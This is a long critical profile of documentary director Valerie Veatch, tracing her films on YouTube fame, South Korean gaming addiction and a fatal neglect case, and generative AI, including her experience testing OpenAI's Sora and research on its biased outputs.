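# Valerie Veatch: documentary director from Me @ the Zoo to Ghost in the Machine

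## Who is Valerie Veatch, and what was her first feature about?

Valerie Veatch (born 1985) is an American documentary filmmaker who has made three features, each about a technology that was then becoming part of ordinary life. *Me @ the Zoo* (2012), which she directed with Chris Moukarbel, is about online video and one of its first celebrities. *Love Child* (2014) is about online gaming in South Korea. *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) is about generative AI, software trained on large collections of text, images or video to produce new material of the same kind on request. It links that software to eugenics, the Victorian scientist Francis Galton's name for the discredited programme of improving humanity by controlling who has children. All three films premiered at Sundance, the independent film festival in Utah. HBO showed the first two. American public television broadcast the third on 14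 September 2026, according to PBS's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026).

### Training and early work

Veatch comes from Seattle and studied at the New School in New York. She graduated in 2007 in critical theory and media studies, according to her entry in Sundance Film Festival's film guide, *ME @THE ZOO_* (2012). AIDC's *Valerie Veatch*, a later biography for an Australian documentary conference, lists her subject as culture and media studies and her school as the New School for Social Research. In an interview, The New Current's *valerie veatch ghost in the machine* (2026), Veatch named Eugene Lang College, the New School's undergraduate liberal arts school.

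Veatch said she began making "little essay docs" at Lang, short films of her reflections on media and technology, and she traces much of her later work to them. Her thesis adviser was McKenzie Wark, a professor of culture and media. On her New School faculty page, *McKenzie Wark*, Wark says she teaches ways to think critically about contemporary life through its media and culture, a description that also fits Veatch's films. Two decades later, Veatch interviewed Wark for *Ghost in the Machine*. The festival guide also lists a short film from Veatch's student years, *Revolution in Three Acts* (2006), about methods of social and political agitation.

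An essay film is a documentary organised around an argument instead of a character or an event. Veatch has given two accounts of her experience with the form. She told The New Current about her student essays, and in the same month she said in Filmmaker Magazine's *We Will Be Passing Out Little NOT AI Buttons to Our Audiences* that she "hadn't made an 'essay doc' before" *Ghost in the Machine*. She probably meant a feature-length one. If so, the remark fits *Me @ the Zoo*, which has plenty of ideas about media but organises them all around one person's life.

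### From art video to portrait

In a statement for the premiere of *ME AT THE ZOO*, Moukarbel and Veatch recall that the film began as a long art video for Rhizome, a New York arts organisation, and was about performance rather than any particular person. A generation had grown up on reality television and social media, and it seemed to them that acting as somebody else was losing ground to playing oneself. Anyone with a video camera could turn their life into a kind of show.

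The directors looked for people who did this on purpose. They filmed for a few months at the New York Reality TV School, which helped students get cast on reality shows by teaching them to remake themselves as characters. Thinking about performance and technology then led the directors to video blogging, where people were doing something similar without a school or a casting director.

Moukarbel had already experienced online notoriety. He had finished a master's degree in fine art at Yale in 2006. His short film *World Trade Center*, which upstaged the release of Oliver Stone's feature on the same subject, had spread across YouTube and started a public argument about intellectual property on the web.

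In 2009 the pair met Cara Cunningham, then known publicly as Chris Crocker. She announced her transition and her present name in August 2021. In a statement quoted in PinkNews' *‘Leave Britney Alone’ star begins transition and reintroduces herself to the world* (2021), she explained that "Crocker" was a stage name and had never been her surname. She had to pick it as a teenager, when strangers were sending her threats online.

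Cunningham came from a small town in Tennessee and had been posting videos from her bedroom since the days of MySpace. In September 2007 she uploaded a tearful plea to the press and public to leave the singer Britney Spears alone. By January 2012 it had more than 42 million views, according to IBTimes' *Sundance Film Festival 2012* (2012). Many viewers came to laugh, and much of the response was abusive.

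Moukarbel told the magazine Out that Cunningham's story came to seem much more important than the other subjects the directors had been considering, and that it also let them explore the same ideas. Cunningham gave the directors free access to everything she had shot since 2006, according to Out's *Hot List 2012* (2012). That archive ran to thousands of videos. The film mixes them with new footage, as Interview's *Chris Crocker, Beyond Britney* reported, and with response videos, which other users recorded in answer to hers.

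Much of the film already existed, so most of the work was editing, which the directors shared with Jesse Haas and Matthew Sanchez. They compared the job to connecting dots. In their premiere statement, they wrote that Cunningham's life already existed as a type of film "written on the Internet".

The title comes from "Me at the zoo", a 19-second clip that was the first video uploaded to YouTube. *In the Works* (2011), published on the documentary blog What Not To Doc while the film was in post-production, suggests a good reason for the choice: the person in the clip is in effect asking viewers to look at him and what he's doing, and Cunningham used her videos to ask the same from a town where she could not easily ask in person.

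Cunningham leaves school after being bullied and threatened, and lives with her grandparents, filming herself for hours a day. The Spears video makes her famous. She goes to Los Angeles to make a reality show about her life, but the deal collapses and she returns to Tennessee to work out what else she might be. The directors surround her story with the comments, parodies, imitations and threats that other users sent back. Reflecting on her public missteps, Cunningham says, "I was playing with perceptions of me that already existed." The line could have come from the art video for Rhizome, and it describes what the reality-TV students were paying to learn.

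### Money, festivals and a sale

In 2011 Moukarbel and Veatch used the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to seek $19,000 for their small production, to cover editing, music rights and graphics. Interview magazine reported that they had by then been working on the film for three years and that a $550 pledge would buy a personal thank-you video from Cunningham. The campaign raised nearly $30,000 before fees.

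They also had experienced help. Jack Turner and Nicholas Shumaker produced the film with them, and the executive producers included Michael Stipe, the singer of R.E.M., and the documentary director Rachel Grady, according to What Not To Doc's *2012 Sundance Docs in Focus* (2012). Sundance placed the film in its US Documentary Competition, although neither of them had directed a feature documentary before.

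Realscreen's *Sundance 2012* (2012) reported on 17 January 2012 that HBO's documentary division had secured the US broadcast rights to *Me @ the Zoo*. The film premiered on 21 January at the Temple Theatre in Park City. (The New Current's interviewer dates the premiere to 2014, the year of *Love Child*.) The film went on to other festivals, including True/False and Provincetown, and HBO broadcast it on 25 June 2012. The day before the broadcast, The New York Times ran a piece by Jon Caramanica headlined "Watching Others Watching Me, or Reflection in the YouTube Age".

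In October, *Me @ the Zoo* won the Non-Fiction Award in the Noves Visions section at Sitges, the festival of fantasy and horror film in Catalonia, according to the full list of winners in Catalan News' *Sitges Film Festival’s Best Movie Award goes to ‘Holy Motors’* (2012). The section's jury gave its main award to Kim Nguyen's *Rebelle*. Interviewers have since called the documentary's prize the "New Vision Award", which is less exact. The film came out on iTunes, Amazon and other on-demand services on 15 January 2013, according to What Not To Doc's *On VOD* (2013).

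### What the critics made of it

Reviewers mostly liked the film, with reservations, and they disagreed about whether Cunningham could carry ninety minutes.

Rabin (2012), in *Nathan Rabin @ Sundance 2012*, gave the film a B and called it a "surprisingly empathetic character study" of Cunningham, whom the internet had mostly mocked. He also saw it as a warning about fame without achievement. When the film reached television, his publication, The A.V. Club, ran almost the same text under the title *Me @ The Zoo*. This version added a comparison with the reality series Spears had made with her then husband, and judged Cunningham the better artist of self-exposure. The warmest review, Stage and Cinema's *WHY THE CAGED BOY SINGS*, said the film should be "required viewing" for anyone trying to understand the information age and particularly praised the editing.

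Critics also had doubts about the editing. IONCINEMA's review, *ME at the ZOO*, praised the directors for getting a "fresh documentary" out of thousands of clips but found the many response videos a bit frivolous, saying they "confer little enlightenment". Dennis Harvey of Variety, in an extract on Rotten Tomatoes' *Me at the Zoo* page, called the portrait "both exhaustive and frankly exhausting", but said the film's larger ideas and unusual assembly held his interest. Christopher Campbell of Movies.com gave it three out of five and thought it captivating but superficial.

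Don Lewis of Film Threat had the most specific complaint. In *ME @THE ZOO*, Lewis (2012) had nothing against Cunningham but did not think her story merited a whole documentary. He was gripped instead by the websites that invited visitors to slap, beat and torture a cartoon of Spears and later one of Cunningham, and by the users who recorded themselves calling for Cunningham's death. He wanted the film to go further into the psychology of this behavior, but found that it kept returning to Cunningham growing up on camera.

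Lewis and the IONCINEMA reviewer disagree about whether the film needs more or less of the surrounding internet, but I think they noticed the same gap. The film shows a great deal of online behaviour but explains little of it. That is a tolerable fault in a character study, and Rabin, who reviewed it as one, hardly minded. It matters more if the film is supposed to be a critique of the technology.

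### Was it a critique of Silicon Valley?

In 2026 Veatch told The New Current that *Me @ the Zoo* came out when people still thought of the internet as playful and democratising, and that it revealed how platforms "quietly reorder visibility and power". She now sees in it an instinctive criticism of "the myths Silicon Valley was already spinning", including the promises of connection, community and progress. She said she was not sure the film had had the impact her interviewer suggested.

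Sources from the time support some of this. The premiere statement opens with the ways technology "mediates our lives". In the programme note *ME @THE ZOO_*, Groth (2012) describes the film as an exploration of how video sharing and social platforms shape the stories people tell about themselves. *Out* reported that both directors were uneasy with social media. So Veatch was already interested in what platforms do to people when she made the film.

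The companies get much less attention. In their premiere statement, the directors write about performance, reality television and a generation's habits, but never about who owned the platforms or what the owners were promising. Rabin blamed YouTube's comment boards for bringing out the worst in people, and Lewis thought the internet stopped users from seeing one another as human, but none of the reviews quoted here treats the film as a case against YouTube or its owner, Google.

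Nor did it trouble the people who buy films. Veatch told anlen and Cizek, in *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in ‘Ghost in the Machine’*, that difficulty in funding "tech-negative" projects has been a constant of her career. The appeal for $19,000 does suggest that money was short in 2011. But HBO bought *Me @ the Zoo* before an audience had seen it, which would be surprising if the network had taken it for an attack on the technology business. (In 2012 HBO was not itself part of a tech company, so it had less reason to mind.)

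The directors raised part of the film's budget on Kickstarter, where the public pledged more than one and a half times what they had asked for. Veatch now counts that kind of online community among Silicon Valley's myths, but the campaign does not show what she thought of the platform's owners in 2011. By 2026 she was openly critical, telling The New Current that her new film treats artificial intelligence as a product of "colonial, patriarchal, capitalist, extractive forces". The 2012 premiere statement was much less pointed.

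## What did Love Child ask about gaming and addiction?

Veatch's second feature, *Love Child* (2014), starts with a criminal case. In September 2009 a three-month-old girl in Suwon, just south of Seoul, died of malnutrition while her parents played Prius Online at an internet café, in sessions of up to 12 hours. In this fantasy role-playing game, each player looks after a childlike companion called an Anima. The girl was named Sarang, Korean for "love", which gave the film its title. Her parents' lawyer blamed internet addiction, the compulsive use of games or online services, which is not universally accepted as a medical disorder. The film brought Veatch closer to the companies behind the technology than *Me @ the Zoo* had, because an addiction defence raises the question of who made the game so hard to stop playing.

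### The death and the trial

The parents came home from an all-night session on 24 September and found their daughter dead. She was born prematurely and, according to Kotaku Australia, weighed 2.9 kilograms at birth and 2.5 at death. The couple went into hiding after the autopsy, and police arrested them the following March.

Early accounts of how much the parents played vary widely. Associated Press (2010) reported a police figure of four to six hours a day at the café. Prosecutors later put the average at ten, according to CBS News' *Gaming Addicts Guilty of Starving Baby to Death*. They also said the parents often fed the baby rotten formula and beat her when she cried. Absorption in a game might explain missed feeds but hardly beatings, which the film's reviewers don't mention.

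Headlines that said the couple raised a virtual child while their real one starved were roughly right, but the virtual character, an Anima, is less like a baby than that suggests. She follows the player around, has moods and helps in battles. At one high level of the game she is killed, and the player can pay in game currency to revive her, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Love Child’ Game Over* (2014). The writer wondered whether the parents thought a real death could be undone too. The parents' reported words in court were apologies and don't support this guess.

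The couple confessed to involuntary manslaughter. Jung explains in *Director of ‘Love Child,’ A Documentary On Gaming Addiction in South Korea* that the country's criminal code allows a lighter sentence for someone impaired by addiction to alcohol or drugs. The couple's court-appointed lawyer sought the same allowance for gaming, arguing that they could no longer tell the virtual world from the real one. Prosecutors asked for five years. On 28 May 2010, the court sentenced each parent to two years and suspended the mother's sentence.

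Coverage of the film treats this as a win for the defence. Andrew Salmon, a journalist who reported on the case and appears throughout the film, says in it that the sentencing set "a far-reaching legal precedent" for treating game addiction as a mitigating factor. News reports from the time give this less support. CBS News quoted the court as calling the crime "unforgivable beyond any excuse or reason". A New York Times report, reposted on a blog as *Internet Addiction* (2015), says the judge suspended the mother's sentence because she was seven months pregnant and needed "mental stability". Neither report mentions addiction as a reason for leniency. Neither is a full account of the ruling, so the court may still have accepted the argument, but a sentence shorter than the one prosecutors wanted doesn't prove that it did.

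Sources also disagree on how long the father spent in prison. In the Guardian that July, McCurry (2010) gave his sentence as two years. The same month, Global Voices' *South Korea* (2010) reported that the couple had been sentenced "last week" to a year and six months, which could reflect an appeal. According to most later accounts, he served one year. Kotaku Australia's reviewer wrote that the court imposed no prison time and that the father volunteered for it. This contradicts the 2010 reports and is probably a garbled version of something in the film. Chayka, in *Does Internet Addiction Excuse the Death of an Infant?*, says the film suggests that he served his year largely out of guilt.

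The 2010 case doesn't seem to have set a broad precedent. In 2022 a Korean attorney told The Asia Business Daily that defendants now rarely claim diminished capacity and that courts seldom reduce a sentence for it. In a very similar case in 2026, a couple in their twenties in Daejeon allegedly left their seven-month-old son alone while they played at internet cafés, and he died weighing three kilograms. Prosecutors charged them with child abuse murder, a heavier offence than child abuse resulting in death, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Parents in Their 20s Let 7-Month-Old Die of Starvation*.

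### From one couple to a country

Veatch heard about the case in 2010, and has credited both the BBC and the Italian news, which she saw while travelling in Rome. She had already made a student documentary about prostitutes in the virtual world Second Life. She and her producer, David Foox, reached the family through the lawyer. In Life+Times' *Filmmakers Valerie Veatch and David Foox Explore Internet Addiction In “Love Child”* (2012), an interview during production, she said that holding the parents responsible "isn't our role". Foox called the film's point of view "compassionate".

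Veatch spent about eight weeks in Korea but only one afternoon with the couple. They do not speak in the finished film. She told Kotaku Australia that this was partly to protect their privacy and partly because she didn't think they were "very good characters". The film instead features police officers, psychologists, game designers, young players and the manager of the café where the couple played.

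The explanation in their interviews has as much to do with South Korea as with one couple. The government spent heavily on broadband in the 1990s, and by 2010 more than 90 percent of households had it, according to *SKorea targets Internet addicts; 2 million hooked* (Yoon, 2010). Players still went out to 24-hour cafés, known as PC bangs, because their friends were there. Veatch had assumed that gaming was isolating and told Life+Times that the biggest change in her thinking was finding it so sociable. The café offered company to the couple, whose families disapproved of them, according to Chayka.

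The game also provided an income. The couple lived mainly by earning currency in the game and selling it to other players for real money, which is known as gold farming. The New York Times report put sales of game items at more than $1.2 billion in 2009, and described a husband and wife who paid the rent on their swimsuit shop that way in winter. The café sold ten hours for the price of seven, and the lawyer says in the film that his clients "were trying to save money". They also belonged to a guild, a team of players whose members have to play more as the guild advances. Scientific American's *New Film Examines if Internet Addiction Led to a Baby's Death*, written after a 20-minute preview, concluded from all this that calling the couple addicts oversimplified their situation. That is correct, although a person can earn a living from a game and still be unable to stop playing it.

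The state was treating gaming as a public health problem. By official figures, two million of the country's 49 million people were "Internet addicts". The government offered treatment at roughly 200 counselling centres and hospitals and had trained more than 1,000 counsellors, according to Jung. DW's *Net Addiction among Kids Growing in S. Korea* reported that some critics called this a waste of taxpayers' money. Veatch filmed at a clinic in Seoul that tried to make patients dislike games by showing them ten minutes of peaceful nature scenes, then a gaming video, then a clip meant to provoke unpleasant feelings. The law also barred children under 16 from playing online between midnight and 6 a.m., but Foox said that children got round it with their grandparents' identity numbers.

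One Korean game designer says in the film that the job is to "make users happy by reflecting their desires in games". Chayka compares developers to cigarette manufacturers adjusting their tobacco, since both profit when customers can't stop. The head developer of Prius argues instead that games can teach empathy. Veatch presents both views without choosing between them. She also includes a police interrogator who has no patience for these arguments and says that feeding a baby is a basic human responsibility that nobody has to be taught.

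### What Veatch wanted from it

Veatch described her films to Hyphen's *Film* (2014) as a way to "create space for dialogue", and said viewers should understand how the death happened by the end of *Love Child*. Her interest extended beyond Korean gamers. She told Chayka that people are partly aware that technology is using them. The whole project came from a feeling she described as "It feels like my phone is using me."

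On the day of the HBO broadcast in 2014, Veatch told WBUR in *New HBO Documentary 'Love Child' Looks At Gaming Addiction* that she was "a techno-utopian" who loved networked technologies, but that these games "are designed to be addicting" and citizens ought to challenge the tech world and ask for better products. At Sundance that January, she had said in Science Friday's *The Internet’s Dark Side, Exposed in Three New Films* that gaming addiction is "a problem today but it won't always be a problem", and pointed to Korean companies that were developing games to treat illness.

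John Legere, then chief executive of the mobile network T-Mobile, backed *Love Child* as its executive producer and appeared with Veatch at a New York event recorded in Asia Society's *Director Q&A* (2014). Nothing suggests that he shaped the film's argument. Still, a technology executive's support is hard to reconcile with Veatch's later complaint that "tech-negative" projects struggle to get funding, unless he did not see the film as tech-negative.

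Editing took a year and a half. The film premiered in January 2014 in Sundance's World Cinema Documentary Competition, two years after *Me @ the Zoo*, and Veatch told the Film Society of Lincoln Center (2014) that she was "shocked to get programmed again". In May it screened at the Jeonju International Film Festival in South Korea, which made her nervous because the government was considering a tax on game companies to pay for addiction treatment and the subject had become political. The festival was next to a college campus, and many students came and, by her account, thanked her for not judging. HBO broadcast the film on 28 July.

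### Investigation or meditation?

American reviewers were more critical. *'Love Child' Review and the Troublesome Case of Online Gaming Addiction* (Freilich, 2014), published by the review site Pajiba, called the film an "unfocused mess." Freilich granted that Veatch had interviewed the right people, but he found the 75-minute film padded with game footage, retro digital graphics, and a detour into Korean religions and shamans. He also thought it gave viewers too little information to decide whether gaming addiction is an illness. Complex's *"Love Child" and the Case of Infant Death and Video Games* (2014) gave the film three stars out of five and similarly complained that Veatch presents addiction both as a real affliction and as a dubious social label, without choosing between them. It also criticized the film for making the parents, the emotional core of the story, an afterthought.

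Kotaku Australia's reviewer noticed the same indecision but minded it less. He recommended the film to newcomers as "refreshingly diplomatic" on a subject that often provokes panic. Veatch had left the matter open on purpose. When he asked her about addiction, she said she wasn't sure the word was right for video games and called it a "flawed paradigm".

Chayka, writing in Pacific Standard, makes the best case for doing so. He calls the film a meditation rather than a straightforward investigation, and thinks it is valuable because it makes viewers consider what technology does in their own lives whenever they unlock a phone. He was well placed to respond that way because he had spent about two years of his teens absorbed in another Korean game, Ragnarok Online. He now considers that an addiction, though he didn't at the time. He regrets little of it but feels that the game's engineers manipulated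 him.

This is a fair answer to the charge that Veatch never makes up her mind, but it works less well for the court case. A meditation can leave the nature of addiction unsettled, but whether a judge reduced a sentence because of addiction is a matter of record. More investigation would have helped here, because the film's claim to wider importance depends on Salmon's statement that a judge did.

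### Was the film ahead of the science?

In 2026 Veatch said that it was. In one sense the dates support her, because the World Health Organization included gaming disorder in the revision of its International Classification of Diseases that member states adopted in 2019, five years after the film's premiere. A person with the disorder has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other activities and continues despite harm, normally for at least a year.

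Researchers were debating whether gaming could be addictive well before Veatch made *Love Child*. *In the Literature* (2008), in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, described how some psychologists already compared excessive gaming to compulsive gambling and drug abuse. The medical article *Internet addiction*, written while American psychiatrists were revising their diagnostic manual, opens with a Korean man who died after a 50-hour gaming session. It then discusses the "thorny debate about whether internet addiction exists at all" and warns that prevalence estimates rest on questionable scales and skewed samples. The manual came out in May 2013, eight months before the film's premiere, and listed the condition as one for further study. Korea also had treatment centres before the film was made, and Veatch filmed in one of them.

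If the WHO's decision vindicated anyone in *Love Child*, it was the defence lawyer, who said his clients had a disorder. Veatch doubted the whole idea, and her doubts still have some support. Some researchers objected to the WHO's diagnosis because the evidence was thin and the criteria borrowed too much from drug addiction; others replied that clinics needed a common definition for patients they were already seeing. The research review *Journey to the East* found that Korean papers often prefer "dependence" or "overuse" to "addiction", and that few of them stress the diagnosis. *Natural recovery and gaming disorder* describes a Korean man who for two or three years spent nearly 12 hours in a PC bang almost every night, about as long as Sarang's parents did at their worst. He never sought treatment for it. One case doesn't show how common that is, but it suggests that hours of play are a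 poor guide to who needs treatment.

South Korea ended its night-time ban on children's gaming in January 2022, the same month the WHO's new classification took effect. Veatch's interviewees were still arguing over the ban in 2014.

Veatch did not release another feature until 2026.

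## How did she come to make a film about generative AI?

Veatch told The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, in 2026 that she was "still kind of optimistic about technology" when she made her first two films. In the same interview, she could find nothing positive in AI. Her view began to change in late 2024, when she was not making films and a friend signed her up to test an unreleased video generator.

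### Inside the Sora artist programme

Veatch gave her fullest account on the podcast Computer Says Maybe in spring 2026. A family friend had made a song on his phone with AI. Veatch sent it to another friend, who was testing software for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and he added her to the test group. The software was Sora, which makes short video clips from written prompts. OpenAI had announced it in February 2024 but not yet released it. Stiff's *Valerie Veatch on Ghost in the Machine and Doing the Cringe*, an interview for the 2026 Hot Docs festival in Toronto, quotes her as saying she joined about a year and a half earlier, which would be the autumn of 2024.

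About 60 artists swapped their results on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Veatch enjoyed it at first. She could type "mountain" and get a mountain, which to a filmmaker was "like gold dust". Her first piece was called *Uncanny Valley*, after the term for the unease people feel at figures that look almost human.

She soon noticed things in the output that she hadn't asked for. She told anlen and Cizek that a prompt for women standing in a coffee shop might produce a woman who wore less with each new version. She said that Sora would not show women in positions of power, and that prompts for jobs associated with manual labour produced people with darker skin. She wrote to OpenAI that filmmakers would reject the product, and offered to help fix it.

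The next day, by Veatch's account, another artist posted about a hundred thumbnails on Slack. The artist, a woman of colour, had uploaded a selfie and asked for a scene of herself in an art gallery. The results kept her braids and outfit but repeatedly gave her white skin. Posts in the group normally drew dozens of cheerful emoji, but almost nobody except Veatch responded to this one. When Veatch contacted her privately, the artist said she didn't want to upset OpenAI, because she hoped it would keep reposting her work on Instagram.

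OpenAI released Sora to the public that December. Veatch recalls its chief executive, Sam Altman, joining the Slack channel to say that he read every post and loved them all. She concluded that either this was untrue or he had seen the whitened portraits and done nothing. In January 2025 she finally got a call with one person from the company, who told her that its engineers didn't take social issues seriously. The person referred her to an outside specialist in diversity and "equity initiatives in tech". Veatch found this insulting because she thought she was reporting a fault in the product.

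OpenAI sounds more receptive in some of Veatch's accounts than in others. She told anlen and Cizek that the company's artist liaison gave her a document in which to collect her research, and on the podcast she recalled the group's moderators thanking her for the reminder. But in *The gen AI Kool-Aid tastes like eugenics*, an article for The Verge, Pulliam-Moore (2026) quotes her summary of the feedback as "This is very cringe to be bringing up", with nothing to be done about it. All three accounts could be true, since the correspondence lasted weeks, though the quoted feedback is clearly her paraphrase. None of the three sources includes a reply from OpenAI.

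OpenAI then invited her to a screening of Sora films at the Metrograph, a New York cinema. She went to find out what she was missing and, in her words, "decided that everyone was a fascist". Before flying home, she pitched a critical film about AI to several people who commission documentaries. She says they told her they respected her work but she was wrong about AI, and that their companies had AI projects under way.

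Veatch doesn't name these commissioners, so her account is the only source for their reasons, and they may have had others. She had not released a feature in more than ten years, and she has said she wasn't sure her research would become a film. She also told the podcast that a film about technology is very hard to sell without a central character, and hers had none.

### How well does the evidence support her?

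On bias, Veatch cites an investigation by the magazine WIRED, which Landymore describes in *OpenAI's Sora Has a Small Problem With Being Hugely Racist and Sexist*. WIRED wrote 25 simple prompts, such as "a pilot" or "a disabled person", and ran each one ten times. The chief executives and professors were all men, none of the pilots were women, and the flight attendants, nurses and receptionists were all women. Every disabled person was in a wheelchair. OpenAI gave WIRED a slightly more forthcoming answer than the one Veatch remembers. It said that bias was a problem across the industry and that it was researching changes to its training data and to users' prompts, but it declined to give details.

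Two academic studies found similar patterns. Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues ran 12 prompts ten times each for *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025). Every nurse and secretary in the resulting videos was a woman. The prompt for a chief executive specified that it "could be male or female", but all ten runs produced a man. Doctors were more evenly split. The researchers acknowledge that they used few prompts and runs, but ten men in ten runs is hard to attribute to chance.

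In the largest test, *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026) made 3,660 clips, mostly of plain faces or objects, and used an image-recognition model to turn each clip into a list of numbers. They used these numbers to measure whether clips of, say, janitors were closer to clips of Black people or of white people, and expressed the gap as an effect size, where anything above 0.8 counts as large.

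The results show that Veatch was right about the direction of the bias linking skin colour to work but overstated its extent. For five jobs associated with white workers, such as lawyer and scientist, the clips leaned strongly white, with an average effect of 0.93. For five associated with Black workers, such as janitor and bus driver, they still leaned white, but less so, with an average effect of 0.27. More generally, the clips tended to be whiter for occupations with a higher share of white workers in American employment statistics.

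Sun and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to avoid bias. This reduced the lean towards men and white people in jobs where they dominate, but it made janitors and postal workers more often Black than white, replacing one stereotype with another. Veatch was right to call the bias a product fault, but OpenAI could not have fixed it by quietly rewording users' prompts.

None of these studies tested her two most disturbing examples. None measured whether women lose clothing as a user asks for new versions, and none used uploaded photographs of real people. Veatch told Pulliam-Moore that the software understood an art gallery to be a "white space", but this is a guess about the cause. Sora also didn't always whiten people. When WIRED asked for "an interracial couple", seven of the ten clips showed two Black people.

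### The artists' protest

Other testers besides Veatch had grievances. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that on 26 November 2024 a group of artists in the early-access programme gave the public access to Sora through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Shibu puts their number at 16 in *Testers Leak OpenAI's New AI Video Generator*. In an open letter quoted by the Latin Times, the group said OpenAI had promised to make them creative partners but was using them for "art washing", and told the company that artists "are not your unpaid R&D". OpenAI shut off access after about three hours.

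OpenAI replied that hundreds of artists had helped shape Sora and its safeguards. They took part voluntarily and did not have to give feedback or even use the tool, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). This answers a charge of coercion better than one of exploitation, since people can be exploited even when they volunteer.

The protest supports what Veatch says about unpaid labour. Her partner, who works in business, had listened to the group's calls and told her that OpenAI was taking advantage of the artists. She agreed, but said she hadn't minded and had thought it "kind of fun". The protest is weaker support for her wider position. She now argues for what she calls "refusal", not using generative AI at all, whereas the leakers said they were not against AI, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists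 Recruited as Beta Testers*.

### What became of Sora

OpenAI released a second version of Sora, with sound and a social app, in September 2025. Six months later it announced that it was closing the product. The app shut down on 26 April 2026, and the service that let other companies build on Sora was due to end on 24 September, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*.

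Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of scarce computing power and that OpenAI wanted to focus on fewer things. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* added that users were losing interest, and quoted the company as saying that the Sora team would keep working on simulations for robotics. The reported reasons for discontinuing the app did not include bias.

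Sora may return as a tool for the people Veatch said would reject it. The Information reported the plan in October 2026 in *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. According to *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a Chinese summary of the story by 杨 (2026), OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora to a start-up founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a third partner. The start-up would sell Sora to film and television makers. The two sides had not settled terms.

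### From white papers to a film

Back in England in early 2025, Veatch searched online for how large language models work. She found a talk by Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies the data used to train AI, on the YouTube channel of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. Veatch started cutting the talk into a timeline, and says it became the spine of the film. She also read "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, and emailed the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote it. Bender wrote back to ask who she was and why she wanted to talk.

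Still angry about New York, Veatch searched for "AI and fascism" and found *Resisting AI*, a book by Dan McQuillan of Goldsmiths, University of London. He was the first person to give her an interview, and they spoke for about two hours. He mentioned almost in passing that the technology had its roots in eugenics. Veatch had not known of the connection or planned a film about eugenics, but after she looked into it, it became the film's central historical claim.

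She kept reading papers, following their footnotes and emailing the authors, and she asked those who replied if she could record a video call. Sources differ on how many people she interviewed. She told Filmmaker Magazine "over 36", anlen and Cizek counted nearly 40, and Goldsmiths' *AI’s deep political project revealed in new documentary* puts the number at more than 40.

Veatch was stunned that all of them seemed to be telling parts of the same story. I think the way she found them explains much of that. Critics tend to cite other critics, and a search for "AI and fascism" is unlikely to turn up anyone who finds the comparison far-fetched. An essay film doesn't have to balance its speakers, but their agreement shouldn't be counted as forty independent confirmations of its argument.

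Veatch interviewed people without having them sign releases first. She told Filmmaker Magazine that she was using their research in an argument of her own, and wanted them to see the finished film before they agreed to be in it. This was generous but risky, because any of them could have dropped out at the end.

Veatch did not extend that invitation to technology executives. She said she wouldn't trust a story that featured their voices, which already fill the newspapers. When Pulliam-Moore asked if she had wanted to interview the heads of the companies, she laughed and said, "Am I going to hug Sam Altman on camera?" The choice kept her independent of them, but her film grew out of a complaint against one company, and hearing that company's side would have strengthened the film.

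She edited the film herself, often in the middle of the night. At the start of August 2025 she still had nearly eight hours of selected material, which she cut to 110 minutes. The film's structure grew from three sections to five chapters and then eight. She would normally avoid narrating, but she narrates a little in this film because her voice let her move freely between subjects. She named the British director Adam Curtis, known for sardonic films built from archive footage, as the biggest influence on her work.

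### AI images in a film against AI

The version that premiered at Sundance contained AI-generated images, which Veatch used as punchlines. When someone discussed superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, she might cut to a man putting on two pairs of glasses or to a dancing jug of Kool-Aid. (To "drink the Kool-Aid" is to follow a group without question, which is how she described the people around Sora.)

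She thought the jokes were obvious, but her friends and family couldn't tell which images were AI-generated. So she labeled the footage "AI" or "NOT AI" in the corner of the screen. Most of the film is "NOT AI", and the label shows viewers that the footage is real as the subject grows stranger. She also had "NOT AI" buttons made for Sundance audiences. When she collected them, a worker at the manufacturer told her, "I'm worried about what AI will think of this button."

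The film ends by urging viewers to ask why anything needs AI, and anlen and Cizek asked Veatch why the film itself did. She said that her time with the artist group had left something creatively unresolved, and that feminist video artists had long borrowed the look of patriarchy to criticise it. By the time of Hot Docs she had changed her mind. She told Stiff that she had been "a bit pretentious" and that the AI images needed more deliberate framing. She had replaced most of them with licensed footage, though she kept the Kool-Aid. The change makes the film more consistent with its message, but it also means that reviews from January describe a slightly different version from the one on television.

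### Money and release

Veatch has called the film both self-funded and "entirely independently funded". According to *‘What’s happening is horrifying’*, an interview with O'Sullivan (2026) published by the British site The Nerve, her father and aunt invested, and a grant paid for the archive footage after Sundance accepted the film. She hasn't published a total, but she told anlen and Cizek that meeting the technical guidelines of a company like Netflix or HBO costs at least $1 million. That explains some of the film's rough look, and the rest is due to the webcam.

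After the premiere in January 2026, the public television series Independent Lens acquired the film. Viewers could rent it from late March on Kinema, a platform that also arranges community screenings. Veatch said more than a hundred groups had asked to hold one before the official launch. The film played at Hot Docs, had two screenings at the Seattle festival in May and opened in UK cinemas on 5 June. PBS broadcast it on 14 September and put it on YouTube, where Veatch had said Americans could watch it free for three months. Screenings continued through November.

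YouTube belongs to Google, one of the companies developing the technology Veatch wants people to refuse, but this doesn't seem to trouble her. She told the podcast she liked the idea of grandparents finding the film on television while children "trip over" it online.

### The other AI documentary

Sundance also showed *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks whether the world will be safe for his child. His interviewees include Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Focus Features distributed the film in the United States and Universal elsewhere.

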